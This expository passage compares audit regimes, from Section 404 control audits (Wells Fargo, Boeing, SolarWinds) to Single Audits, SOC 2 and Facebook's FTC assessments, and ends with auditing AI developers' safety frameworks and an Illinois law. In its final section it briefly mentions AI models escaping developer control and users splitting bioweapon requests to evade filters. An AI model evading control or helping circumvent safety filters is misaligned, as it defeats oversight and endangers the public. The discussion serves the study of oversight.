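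Boeing's auditor, Deloitte & Touche, gave the company clean ICFR opinions for 2018 and 2019. The controls that mattered most to passengers governed how Boeing's engineers worked out how the software could fail, and how the company told regulators and pilots about it. Under the scoping rule, these are operations and compliance controls, and their failure does not by itself put a wrong number in the accounts.

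The financial consequences were very large, unlike those of the fees at Wells Fargo. Boeing earned more than $10 billion in 2018 and made a loss in 2019, largely because of expected payments to airlines and the higher cost of building the aircraft. The audit covered the controls over those estimates. Boeing spreads the cost of an aircraft programme over the number of aircraft it expects to build, so after the grounding its accountants needed realistic production plans from the factory. If the company had hidden a delay from its accountants, the auditor might have found a material weakness.

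The same rule applies to Boeing as to the press guards at the valve manufacturer, on a far larger scale. An unsafe product can wipe out a year's profit while ICFR remains effective, provided the company records the loss correctly. Shareholders learn the cost of the failure from reliable accounts, but only after it has happened, and the audit is not designed to warn them or the passengers beforehand.

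### SolarWinds and the meaning of "accounting controls"

The SEC has tried to regulate some operational controls through another law, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. A provision of that Act, now Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act, requires companies to maintain "internal accounting controls" that provide four assurances. One is that people have access to assets only as management has authorised.

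SolarWinds sells Orion, software that organisations use to manage their computer networks. Covington's *Court Narrows SolarWinds Case to Company's Pre-Cyberincident Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) describes how hackers working for a foreign state compromised Orion and used it to enter the systems of many public companies and government bodies, in an attack that became known as Sunburst. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown.

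The SEC's argument depended on the meaning of "assets". Davis Polk's *Mixed result for SEC in cyber disclosure case against SolarWinds* explains that the agency treated the company's defences against unauthorised access to its "most critical assets" as internal accounting controls, and so argued that weak defences broke the law. According to Debevoise's *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case* (2024), no federal court had previously had the chance to evaluate this theory. The Act's wording gives the theory some support, since it does not limit "assets" to cash and stock, and a software company's code may well be worth more than its physical goods.

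Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected it on 18 July 2024. He held that the provision covers only controls meant to ensure the "accuracy and completeness of the financial information" behind a company's annual and quarterly reports, as quoted in Mondaq's *Cyber Experts React to Court Decision in the SEC's SolarWinds Enforcement Action*. He reasoned that the word "accounting" limits the kind of control Congress had in mind, and that the surrounding text deals with transactions and financial records. He added that if every control protecting something valuable were an accounting control, as the SEC's reading implied, the agency could regulate how a company hires night guards, which padlocks it buys and how a water park keeps its visitors safe.

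The water park example is close to the subject of safety audits. Visitors' goodwill is valuable to the park, and an accident would destroy it, so the accounting law would cover the safety of the slides under the SEC's reading. The judge took this as a sign that the reading was wrong.

The ruling leaves some computer security within ICFR. Suppose the building-supplies wholesaler gives a password for its general ledger to anyone who asks. An intruder could change the inventory figure, so controlling who has the password helps keep the accounts accurate. The defences around a product such as Orion are different, because a hacker can tamper with the product without altering the company's books.

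The decision also has limited authority. It comes from one trial judge and interprets the 1977 Act, while ICFR has its own definition, which includes a clause on safeguarding assets. But the SEC wrote that clause partly because of the 1977 Act, and the judge's reading fits the PCAOB's view that safeguarding matters to the auditor only where a loss could lead to a misstatement.

The SEC had also claimed that SolarWinds' disclosure controls were deficient because staff did not promptly tell the senior managers responsible for disclosure about security problems. The judge dismissed that claim too. Downes, Friedlander and Prager (2024), in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*, say the ruling curtailed the SEC's authority to bring charges over internal accounting controls. They are lawyers at a firm that advises companies, but their description is fair.

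The fraud claims that survived concerned voluntary statements SolarWinds had made about its security before the attack. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC's Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds* advised companies to weigh the benefits of publishing such statements in detail against the risk that the SEC would use them in a lawsuit. A company that follows this advice may publish less, and outsiders would know even less about controls that nobody audits for them.

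In November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims against both defendants. The case ended without a trial, and no appeals court has reviewed the judge's reading of the 1977 Act.

### Links between reporting controls and operations

Wells Fargo and Boeing received clean opinions, but ICFR may still be related to how well a company is run, because managers and accountants often use the same records. If the wholesaler's stock records are wrong, its accounts will be wrong, and its buyers will also order timber it already has and run out of nails.

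Feng, Li, McVay and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in *Does Ineffective Internal Control over Financial Reporting Affect a Firm's Operations?* by studying companies that had disclosed material weaknesses in their controls over inventory. These companies sold through their stock more slowly than companies with effective ICFR, and more often had to write down stock that had lost value. Companies that corrected the weakness then sold through their stock faster. In *Internal Control and Operational Efficiency*, Cheng, Goh and Kim (2018) used a broader measure, estimating how much companies produced from their resources compared with the best performers. Companies with material weaknesses were less efficient on average, and improved after correcting them.

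In *Is Operational Control Risk Informative of Financial Reporting Deficiencies?*, Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Vyas (2018) used data breaches as a sign of weak operational controls. They found that companies that had suffered breaches were more likely to have financial reporting problems later, including weaknesses in ICFR.

None of these researchers could assign weak controls to companies at random, so other causes might explain the pattern. A company that is growing too fast or short of money may neglect both its warehouse and its accounts. The improvement after a correction is better evidence than a comparison between companies, because it is measured within the same company over time. But a company that fixes its controls has often replaced some of its managers too, and the new managers may be why operations improve. The results on breaches may also arise because auditors look harder at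 a company's systems after a breach and find weaknesses that were there all along.

Even if weak ICFR does harm operations, a clean opinion does not show that operations are good. Buyers and accountants use the same stock records, which plausibly explains the inventory result. No comparable record connected the accuracy of Boeing's accounts with the design of its flight-control software. An investor can reasonably treat a material weakness as a warning about the wider company, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the company is well run.

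### What readers expect of the opinion

Wells Fargo's critics expected KPMG's opinion to reveal a large fraud to the public. The audit's defenders answered that it had a different purpose. Going Concern's *KPMG and Wells Fargo* quotes Doug Prawitt, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, as saying that a financial statement audit "is not designed to detect every fraud". An auditor does not have to search for a fraud that has no direct and material effect on the financial statements.

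This describes the rules correctly, but it is a stronger defence of KPMG than of the rules. KPMG knew about some of the misconduct, so its public silence was not a failure of detection. The firm decided that the misconduct meant very little for the accounts, and its opinion had no place to mention it. A more diligent auditor working to the same standard would probably have reached the same opinion.

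The wording of the opinion makes it easy to misunderstand. *Facilitating Auditing's New Early Warning System* (Cunningham, 2004) calls "internal control over financial reporting" a "clunky phrase", which emerged to separate these controls from the many others that companies use. In everyday speech, people shorten it to "internal control", which omits the limit to financial reporting. A senator or a customer who hears that an auditor found a bank's internal control effective could reasonably assume that the bank had control of its staff.

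The opinion also gives readers little detail. AS 2, the PCAOB's first standard for audits of ICFR, barred auditors from issuing a qualified opinion for a material weakness, which would have called the controls effective except for that weakness. Cunningham notes that auditors did not have to disclose significant deficiencies, the less serious category, to the public. A clean opinion can therefore hide considerable differences between companies' controls, even those over financial reporting.

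Cunningham saw the audit as an early warning about a company's future accounts, but he worried that the new standards encouraged too much faith in controls. If readers trust the opinion too much even on financial reporting, they are likely to overestimate it further on subjects it does not cover.

Part of this gap would be easy to close. The auditor's report already explains what ICFR includes, and it could also state that the auditor gives no opinion on whether the company operates safely or obeys the law, apart from the effects on financial reporting. Such a statement would have made it harder to cite KPMG's opinion as evidence that Wells Fargo's sales practices were sound, though it would not have protected the bank's customers.

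### Who watches the excluded controls

Boards oversee companies' operational and compliance controls, internal auditors test them, and regulators inspect many of them. All three groups were active at Wells Fargo while the misconduct continued.

The bank's internal auditors examined the relevant controls directly. In April 2011 they rated the group that monitored branch staff for unethical conduct "Effective", or four out of five. In December 2013 they gave the same rating to the process for detecting improper sales. They did not interview branch staff or try to find out why the violations kept happening. Some of them told the directors' investigators that they took comfort from seeing the bank detect violations and dismiss the people responsible, so the rise in dismissals could be taken as evidence that the controls worked.

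The internal auditors also reviewed the incentive plans for branch employees, mainly by reading the plan documents, and concluded that service and quality measures adequately balanced the sales targets. In July 2012 the head of corporate security emailed senior auditors about a spike in "egregious" sales violations, but they did not follow up. The internal auditors rated the Community Bank's culture "Strong" in 2013 and 2014, although witnesses from their department described culture as "squishy" and hard to test.

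These ratings suggest that simply adding operations to the external audit may not be enough. The internal auditors had a wider scope than KPMG, yet for years they judged the controls favourably. They tested whether the bank responded to violations and paid much less attention to whether its sales targets were causing them. A published audit opinion based on the same test might have reassured investors about the practices that led to the scandal.

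The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, later took action against two of the bank's former internal auditors. In January 2025 it imposed a $7 million penalty on David Julian, the former chief auditor, for failing to plan audits that would detect and document the misconduct and for failing to escalate it adequately. He appealed, and in April the OCC settled with him for $100,000 and with Paul McLinko, a former executive audit director, for $50,000. The smaller sums make it hard to judge how serious the failure was, but the OCC clearly considered reviewing sales practices part of an internal auditor's job.

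The board depended on what managers told it. Before 2014, the quarterly reports on the bank's largest risks did not mention sales practices. The audit committee's papers mentioned them, but without emphasis. The Wells Fargo directors did not find this surprising. They say that nobody thought the violations had a material effect on the financial statements, and that the people responsible worked in the branches and had no part in financial reporting controls. KPMG gave the senators almost the same reasons.

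Materiality to the accounts had thus become a guide to how much attention the audit committee should give to breaches of the law. Section 404 does not require this. The committee also reviewed legal compliance and operational risk, for which the number of customers harmed would have been a better measure than the fees they paid. A narrow audit may therefore do harm inside a company as well as outside it, if directors apply the auditor's threshold to questions it was not designed for.

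None of these bodies publishes an annual opinion like the auditor's. Internal auditors are employees who write for managers and the audit committee. Their reports can be frank partly because outsiders do not read them, and outsiders would have reason to doubt a company's public assessment of itself. Directors can publish an investigation, but Wells Fargo's directors published theirs, after 100 interviews and a search of 35 million documents, only once the scandal was public. Directors also lack the independence of an outside auditor.

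Regulators are independent of the companies they oversee, but they usually publish only penalties and orders, which come after something has gone wrong. Bank examiners' findings are confidential, in part because published criticism could frighten depositors. The Federal Aviation Administration publicly certified the design of Boeing's 737 MAX before airlines flew it. That certificate is the nearest equivalent to a clean opinion on safety in any of these cases, but it covers only whether the aircraft's design met the rules, not whether Boeing's controls over its engineers were effective.

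## Control audits and reviews that cover compliance or operations

American accountants routinely examine controls other than those over financial reporting. Every year they test whether local governments comply with the conditions of federal grants, and they give opinions on the security controls of cloud companies. Each of these audits has its own way of limiting what the auditor has to judge.

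### The Single Audit of federal grants

The federal government attaches conditions to the grants it gives to states, cities, universities and charities. A recipient that spends $1 million or more of federal awards in a year must have a "Single Audit", which covers its financial statements and its federal grants together. The federal regulations that set out this requirement, eCFR's *Audit Requirements*, do not apply to for-profit companies.

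The objective for the grants is compliance with federal statutes, regulations and the terms of each award. That could involve a great many rules, so the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, publishes a Compliance Supplement that lists the ones to test. OMB's *Background, Purpose, and Applicability* (2025) explains that auditors would otherwise have to research many laws for each programme to find out which mattered to the government. The Supplement sorts the rules into 12 types, such as rules on who is eligible for a benefit and which costs a grant may pay for. Since 2019 OMB has generally limited testing to six types for each programme.

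The auditor does not examine every programme either, only what the regulations call "major programs". The auditor first identifies the larger programmes, using a sliding scale set by the regulations. In a county that spends $50 million of federal money, a large programme is one that spends more than 3% of the total, or $1.5 million. The auditor then considers risk, and may skip a large programme with a good record and examine a smaller, riskier one. The programmes examined must make up at least 40% of the county's federal spending, or 20% if the county qualifies as low-risk.

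For each of them the auditor tests both compliance and the controls over it. eCFR's *Standards and scope of audit* requires the auditor to plan enough testing of the controls to support a low assessed risk that they will miss a breach. Suppose the county runs a $6 million programme of free school meals. A clerk checks each family's income form, and a supervisor reviews the clerk's decisions. The auditor tests whether the supervisor did the reviews and whether a sample of the children qualified for the meals.

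The auditor's opinion covers only the second of these tests, the one for compliance. In the Ohio Auditor of State's *Sample Combined Reports on Compliance and Internal Control* (2025), a set of model reports for Single Audits, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the organisation complied with the requirements in all material respects. On the effectiveness of the organisation's controls over compliance, the model report states that "no such opinion is expressed". It describes the testing and lists any serious deficiencies the auditor found.

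If the supervisor never looked at the forms but the children still qualified, a county could therefore get both a clean opinion on compliance and a published material weakness in the same report. Under Section 404, by contrast, a material weakness rules out a favourable opinion.

The arrangement suits the government, which mainly wants to know whether recipients spent its money properly. It may also reflect a lack of criteria for the controls. The Supplement recommends that recipients follow COSO's framework or a federal version of it, but they do not have to use either or evaluate their controls against them. An auditor would find it hard to call controls "effective" without an agreed test of effectiveness, while the grant rules give much more specific criteria for compliance.

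The Single Audit also deals with the lack of a common measure for different breaches, which counted against auditing compliance under Section 404, by using more than one threshold. For the opinion, a breach is material if it would probably influence a reasonable reader's judgement of the recipient's overall compliance with the programme's requirements. For the list of findings, the auditor judges seriousness against one type of requirement at a time, according to eCFR's *Audit findings*, and so does not have to weigh a late report against an ineligible child. The auditor must also report "questioned costs", meaning spending that may have broken the rules, when they exceed $25,000 for one type of requirement.

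In the Ohio guidance's example, questioned costs of $50,000 may prevent a clean opinion on a $750,000 programme but not on a $10 million one. The auditor reports the $50,000 as a finding in both cases. Each finding must state the rule, what the auditor found, the cause, the possible effect, and whether the problem looks isolated or systemic. A reader learns far less from a Section 404 opinion.

Single Audits vary in quality. The inspector general of the Department of Housing and Urban Development examined 51 Single Audit reports submitted between April and June 2025 and found deficiencies in 23. The deficiencies include late reports, faulty data and poor reporting, so the figure does not show how many audit opinions were wrong.

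Auditors also depend on OMB to produce the list on time. OMB (2025) published its notice of the 2025 Supplement in November 2025. The Supplement applied to audits of periods beginning after June 2024, and many of those periods had already ended. The 2026 edition was also late, and Schneider Downs (2026), an accounting firm, warned that auditors could not issue their final reports without it.

The Single Audit can establish that the county fed eligible children and charged allowable costs. It does not cover operations, so it cannot establish that the county ran the programme well.

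### Federal agencies and their managers' reports

Federal agency reviews have the widest objective of any regime here. The Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act of 1982 requires the head of each executive agency to evaluate the agency's controls every year and report to the President and Congress. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, sets the standards for those controls. It keeps COSO's three categories of operations, reporting and compliance, and took effect with the 2026 fiscal year. OMB's Circular A-123 gives instructions for the evaluation.

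OMB (2026) revised the circular on 10 March. Managers assess the five components for all three objectives, and must report a material weakness if even one component is not working. The circular then describes a material weakness separately for each objective:

- In external financial reporting, it has the same meaning as under Section 404.
- In operations, it may be a condition that impairs an essential part of the agency's mission, deprives the public of needed services, or significantly weakens safeguards against fraud and waste.
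- In compliance, it is the lack of a process that reasonably ensures the agency will prevent certain violations. These are violations with a direct and material effect on financial reporting, or a significant effect on other reporting or the agency's objectives.

A threshold for operations therefore need not depend on misstatements or money, but this one is loose. Two people could disagree about whether a three-month delay in paying disability benefits deprives the public of a needed service. Under the circular, the agency head generally decides whether a deficiency is serious enough to report outside the agency, so the official responsible for the delay would generally decide whether to report it. The rule on failed components limits this discretion somewhat, and managers should also report deficiencies to the agency's inspector general, who can investigate.

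No outside auditor gives an annual opinion on all of this report. OMB's *Audit Requirements for Federal Financial Statements* (2024) begins its definition of internal control with the three objectives, but then defines internal control over financial reporting "more narrowly". The narrower definition covers reliable statements, the safeguarding of assets, and compliance with laws whose breach could have a material effect on the statements, including those on how an agency uses the money Congress has voted it. The inspector general or an outside accounting firm performs the audit and reports the weaknesses it finds, usually without an opinion on the controls as a whole, though a 2004 law requires one for the Department of Homeland Security.

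The managers' objective is thus much wider than the auditors', and Sarbanes-Oxley may have drawn agencies' attention towards the narrower one. OMB (2004) revised the circular after re-examining it in light of the new requirements for public companies. GAO's 2005 testimony, *Financial Management*, listed six issues that would determine whether the revision succeeded, including vigilance over "the broader range of controls covering program objectives".

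GAO and OMB have since disagreed about who sets the criteria. In its 2026 circular, OMB says GAO's views do not bind the executive branch and blames earlier deference to them for widespread abuse. GAO replied, in a statement to the news site MeriTalk, that the law makes the two bodies responsible for agencies' internal controls in consultation with each other. The circular uses the same objectives and components as the Green Book, so managers would have little difficulty following both.

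Accounting Today's *A strategic reset in federal financial auditing by OMB* quotes OMB's director, Russell Vought, as calling the agencies' financial audits "rote exercises" that fail to ensure sound management. The results of these audits have been poor. Only 18 of the 24 largest agencies received clean opinions for the 2024 fiscal year, and U.S. Treasury's *Financial Management* counts 16 for 2025, with one still to come. But Vought's complaint that the audits do not prevent waste, like the senators' complaint about KPMG, concerns something that a financial audit does not cover. An independent examination of how agencies spend their money will do more to reduce waste than a better financial audit.

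### Opinions on compliance with a chosen set of rules

The AICPA has a general standard for engagements that cover only compliance, AT-C 315 (*Compliance Attestation*). Under it, an accountant can examine whether an organisation has complied with specified laws, regulations, contracts or grant terms. The organisation, or whoever asks for the report, chooses the requirements. Those requirements are also the criteria, so compliance with a vague contract will be hard to audit.

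The accountant gives an opinion on whether the organisation complied in all material respects. Under the standard, the accountant considers the nature and frequency of breaches, which may not be measurable in money, and the needs of the report's readers. The opinion is not a legal ruling, which only a court can give, but the accountant must still understand the requirements well enough to test them, and may need a specialist's help.

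AT-C 315 also covers "agreed-upon procedures", in which the accountant performs a set list of checks and reports the results without giving an opinion. Accountants did this for banks under the 1991 banking Act. An accountant giving an opinion on controls over compliance, rather than on compliance itself, works under the AICPA's general standard for examinations.

The SEC itself requires such an opinion from some firms. Under rules it adopted in 2013, managers of stockbrokers that hold customers' money or securities must state each year whether their controls over compliance with four sets of rules were effective. These four sets cover the firm's capital, the protection of customers' assets, the counting of securities, and the sending of account statements. The firm's auditor then gives an opinion on the managers' statements under a PCAOB standard. As under Section 404, a single material weakness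 makes the controls ineffective. Here, a material weakness means a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or promptly detect a breach of one of the rules. For some of the rules, the breach must also be material.

The brokers' audit shows that accountants can give an opinion on compliance controls once a regulator has chosen the rules. But it is a favourable case, because several of the rules involve calculations that accountants do well, such as working out how much money a broker must keep in a special account for its customers. It is little evidence of whether an accountant could audit a drug company's controls over patient safety.

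### SOC 2 and a company's own commitments

SOC 2 reports are the clearest case of an accountant's opinion that covers operations. Companies commission them to reassure their business customers. "SOC" stands for "System and Organization Controls", and the AICPA writes the standards. A SOC 1 report, by contrast, covers a supplier's controls that matter to its customers' *financial reporting*. A payroll company might obtain one so that its customers' auditors can rely on its figures.

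In a SOC 2 engagement, the company sets the objective, which is to achieve what the AICPA calls its "service commitments and system requirements". Service commitments are the company's promises to customers about the system, made in contracts or published statements. System requirements are how the system must work to keep those promises and satisfy relevant laws and industry guidelines.

Suppose the building-supplies wholesaler keeps its stock records with a cloud company that promises to encrypt them and to restore service within four hours of a failure. Restoring service quickly is an operations objective. The auditor would examine, among other things, how the cloud company manages the encryption keys and whether its staff test the backups.

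A "type 1" report gives an opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably, as of a single date. A "type 2" report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often a year. It also lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions, so a customer can see that, for example, 2 of 25 former employees kept their passwords for too long. Exceptions lead the auditor to qualify the opinion only if they mean that the controls did not give reasonable assurance that the company would meet each of its commitments and requirements.

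A company that sets its own objective could choose one that it cannot fail to meet. The cloud company, for example, might promise only to use "reasonable efforts" to restore service. SOC 2 has several protections against this.

Most importantly, the AICPA, not the company, writes the criteria. These "trust services criteria" cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory in practice, and its criteria include COSO's 17 principles of internal control as well as other requirements, such as restricting access and responding to incidents. A company that promises very little about security must still satisfy all the security criteria, although its promises affect how demanding the controls must be.

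The company must also disclose its principal commitments in its description of the system, and the auditor considers whether the description omits or distorts anything important to its readers. A customer can then see that the promise is only "reasonable efforts" and ask for a better one, or go to a competitor. Disclosure works best for large customers who read the report. The wholesaler may only ask whether the cloud company "has SOC 2", and would learn very little from the answer.

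The criteria let the company choose which of its systems the report covers. It can also leave out availability, in which case nobody tests the four-hour promise, and it can exclude its subcontractors' controls if it says so. These exclusions may be sensible, but a customer has to read the report to find them. SOC 2 reports are usually confidential, so the public cannot check for them.

### A self-chosen objective at Facebook

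A privacy assessment at Facebook shows what can go wrong when a company supplies much of the standard by which an assessor judges it, as also happens in SOC 2 reports. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered Facebook to maintain a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years. The FTC stated the general aim and left Facebook to design the controls. The accounting firm PwC assessed those controls against the programme as Facebook had described it, and concluded that they had operated effectively from February 2015 to February 2017.

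During that period, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The public learned the full scale only in 2018, when Facebook said that up to 87 million people might have been affected. The researcher had collected most of the data before the period began, so the episode does not prove that every control PwC tested was ineffective. But the favourable conclusion would have misled a reader who wanted to know whether Facebook could keep its users' data away from people like the researcher.

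In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty and a new order on Facebook. The order required the assessor to gather and test evidence independently, without relying primarily on what Facebook's managers asserted, and gave the FTC the power to approve or remove the assessor. These changes made the assessment more independent but would not fix a privacy programme whose standards were too low, so the FTC also added specific requirements for the programme, including a privacy review of each new product.

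A company that expects an audit of its promises also has a reason to promise less, much as companies had a reason to publish less about their security after the SolarWinds case. In SOC 2, customers' demands and the compulsory criteria counter this incentive. Where neither exists, a clean report on a company's own commitments may show only that the company was careful about what it promised.

### The PCAOB's 2023 proposal on breaches of the law

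In June 2023 the PCAOB proposed to make auditors of public companies search harder for breaches of the law that could affect the financial statements. The proposal concerned the audit of those statements, so it would not have added a compliance objective to the Section 404 audit.

The PCAOB's existing standard on illegal acts, inherited from the accounting profession, requires auditors to design their work to detect material misstatements from breaches of laws that directly affect the accounts. For other laws, such as those on food safety or pollution, auditors mostly have to act only if they come across signs of a breach. Federal securities law also requires an auditor who learns of a likely illegal act to make sure that the audit committee knows. In serious cases where the board does not respond, the matter must go to the SEC.

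The proposal would have dropped the division between direct and indirect effects. Auditors would have had to:

1. identify the laws and regulations that a company could break with a material effect on its financial statements, including through fines and damages;
2. assess the risk of such breaches and look for information suggesting that one had occurred;
3. evaluate any likely breach, with a specialist's help if necessary, and tell managers and the audit committee about it.

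A $12 million fine for excess emissions would be material to the valve manufacturer with four foundries. Its auditor would have had to consider the emissions rules from the start and look for signs of a breach.

The Board voted three to two to publish the proposal. The Board's only two certified public accountants, Duane DesParte and Christina Ho, dissented. Both objected that the proposal would extend auditors' responsibilities too far, into legal questions outside their expertise, and that the Board had not shown that the benefits would justify the costs. Most of the well over 100 comment letters were critical, especially those from companies and accounting firms. Critics argued that a multinational company is subject to thousands of laws, and that an auditor would have to consider nearly all of them to work out which ones mattered. Many added that auditors would need to hire lawyers, and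 that companies might lose the right to keep legal advice confidential in court if they shared it with their auditors. Investor groups were more favourable, since illegal conduct can destroy a large part of a company's value before any fine appears in its accounts.

The PCAOB held a public roundtable on the proposal in March 2024. That November, a spokesperson said the Board would take no further action on it that year, according to Soyoung Ho's *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now* (2024). In Thomson Reuters' *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules*, Lynn Turner, a former SEC chief accountant, called the decision one of his disappointments with the Board.

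The PCAOB has not adopted the proposal, so the old standard on illegal acts remains in force. Adoption has also become less likely. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) describes the PCAOB as "under siege" since the start of the second Trump administration, with a legislative proposal to eliminate it. In June 2026 the Board asked the public what its future standards should cover and whether it should change its general approach to writing them, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026).

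In both 2003 and 2023, people objected to the cost, mostly those who would have to pay for the work or do it. Nobody produced a reliable estimate for the wider audit either time. The objection about auditors' competence was clearer in 2023. In 2003 the SEC had only observed that auditors did not traditionally test such controls, while the critics in 2023 gave a reason why they should not start.

The SEC's best argument in 2003, the wording of Section 404, was weaker against the new proposal because the PCAOB was not changing the audit's objective, and a large unrecorded fine makes financial statements wrong whichever law the company broke. The closer parallel is the 2004 dispute over weak compliance departments, when some companies also wanted to limit the auditor to breaches with a "direct" effect.

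The Single Audit shows that the objection about competence does not apply to all compliance work. Accountants without law degrees test compliance with federal rules every year, and Ohio's model report includes a disclaimer that the audit is not a legal determination. But OMB does the legal research for these auditors and tells them which requirements to test. The 2023 proposal would have left that research to the auditor of each company, for every law that might matter. The critics were right about this, and a shorter list of laws from the SEC or another regulator would have answered much of their criticism about both cost and competence.

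A list would not have satisfied the senators who wrote to KPMG. The proposal might have required KPMG to investigate Wells Fargo's sales practices sooner and report on them to the audit committee. But the bank's managers already knew about the practices, and the proposal did not require auditors to disclose breaches of the law to the public.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Objective | Who sets it | Criteria | Threshold for failure | Form of the conclusion |
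|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 404 audit | Reliable financial statements | Congress and the SEC | COSO's framework or another suitable one | One material weakness | Opinion on controls |
| Single Audit (grants) | Compliance with grant rules | Congress and OMB | Grant rules, as selected in the Compliance Supplement | Material noncompliance in a major programme; lower thresholds for findings | Opinion on compliance; description of control tests and weaknesses |
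| Federal managers' report | Operations, reporting and compliance | Congress and OMB; agencies set their own specific goals | Circular A-123 and the Green Book | Material weakness, defined separately for each objective | Managers' own statement |
| Federal financial audit | Reliable financial statements, including compliance with laws that materially affect them | Congress and OMB | Federal accounting rules and the relevant laws | Material misstatement; material weakness | Opinion on the statements; usually no opinion on controls |
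| Compliance attestation (AT-C 315) | Compliance with specified requirements | Whoever commissions the work, or a regulator | The requirements themselves | Material noncompliance | Opinion on compliance, or a list of results without one |
| Stockbrokers' compliance report | Compliance with four sets of rules on capital and customers' assets | The SEC | The rules themselves | One material weakness | Opinion on managers' statements about controls and compliance |
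| SOC 2 | The company's service commitments and system requirements | The company | The AICPA's trust services criteria | No reasonable assurance of meeting one or more commitments or requirements | Opinion on the system's description and its controls |

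## What AI laws and company commitments ask auditors to examine

At least twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the severe risks each company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of capability or risk. Several new laws refer to these frameworks. Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether the largest developers follow theirs, and a September 2026 White House accord commits six companies to an outside assessment of their safety controls. Neither the Illinois law nor the accord states its objective as plainly as Section 404 does, so readers have to infer it from the wording.

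### What a safety framework contains

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what these frameworks usually contain. The company lists the dangers it will look for, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. It sets thresholds for each danger and names the safeguards it will need once a model reaches them. It typically also says when it would pause development and who makes these decisions.

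Suppose a developer promises that, before releasing any new model, it will test whether the model can give useful help with biological weapons. If a model scores above a set threshold, the developer will add filters and release the model only if they block at least 95% of dangerous requests in a test. The developer later reports that the filters on its newest model blocked 97%.

An auditor could examine this developer with any of COSO's three objectives in mind:

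- **Reporting:** did the filters really block 97% of the requests, and does the report describe the test fairly?
- **Compliance:** did staff run the tests before release and add the filters when the framework called for them?
- **Operations:** do the filters keep the risk of a biological attack within an acceptable limit?

The developer could do well on the first two and badly on the third. A user might split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts that the test never included.

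In COSO's terms, compliance means obeying laws and regulations, which don't include a company's own framework. A developer that ignores its framework breaks a promise, and it also breaks the law if a law requires it to follow that framework.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

When an auditor tests compliance with a framework, the framework supplies the criteria, so its precision matters. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on each criterion and published all 780 scores, along with the passages and reasoning behind each one.

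Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

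These scores measure how closely the documents match practices from older industries, not how safe the companies are. The researchers acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, that scoring involved judgement, and that a company may do more or less than its document says. Their benchmark came from a 2025 paper by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos is also an author of the scoring study. Someone with a different view of good risk management might have chosen other criteria or weights.

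Some findings depend less on the weights. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. This seriously hinders an audit of operations, because the auditor would have no limit to compare the risk with. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. That makes a compliance audit easy to pass, because a company that has promised only to consider a pause complies by considering one, even if it never pauses.

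The study concludes that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold a company to account. The Facebook privacy assessment had a similar weakness, because Facebook supplied much of the standard PwC used.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. The Act deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological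 or nuclear weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

From 2028, each of these developers must hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The audit's scope is therefore limited to Section 10 of the Act. Under Section 10, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, review it every year, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. This makes the audit's main objective compliance with both the law and the developer's own framework.

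Section 10 also covers part of the reporting objective. It forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, or about whether the developer follows its framework. An auditor checking compliance with Section 10 therefore has to consider whether the developer's safety claims were true. If the invented developer's filters had blocked only 60% of the requests and its managers had known, publishing the 97% figure would have breached Section 10.

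The ban does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was "reasonable under the circumstances". If an engineer had made an honest, understandable mistake in the test, the 97% could be badly wrong without breaching the ban. In an audit of financial statements, by contrast, an honest mistake is still a misstatement, and the auditor wants it corrected. The Illinois auditor might mention the error anyway, but the Act does not clearly require it.

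The Act does not set a limit on risk. The framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and how the developer applies safeguards when a model reaches them, so the developer chooses both. It must also describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deciding to release a model. An auditor can check that the review took place and followed the framework, but the audit duty does not require the auditor to agree with the review's conclusion.

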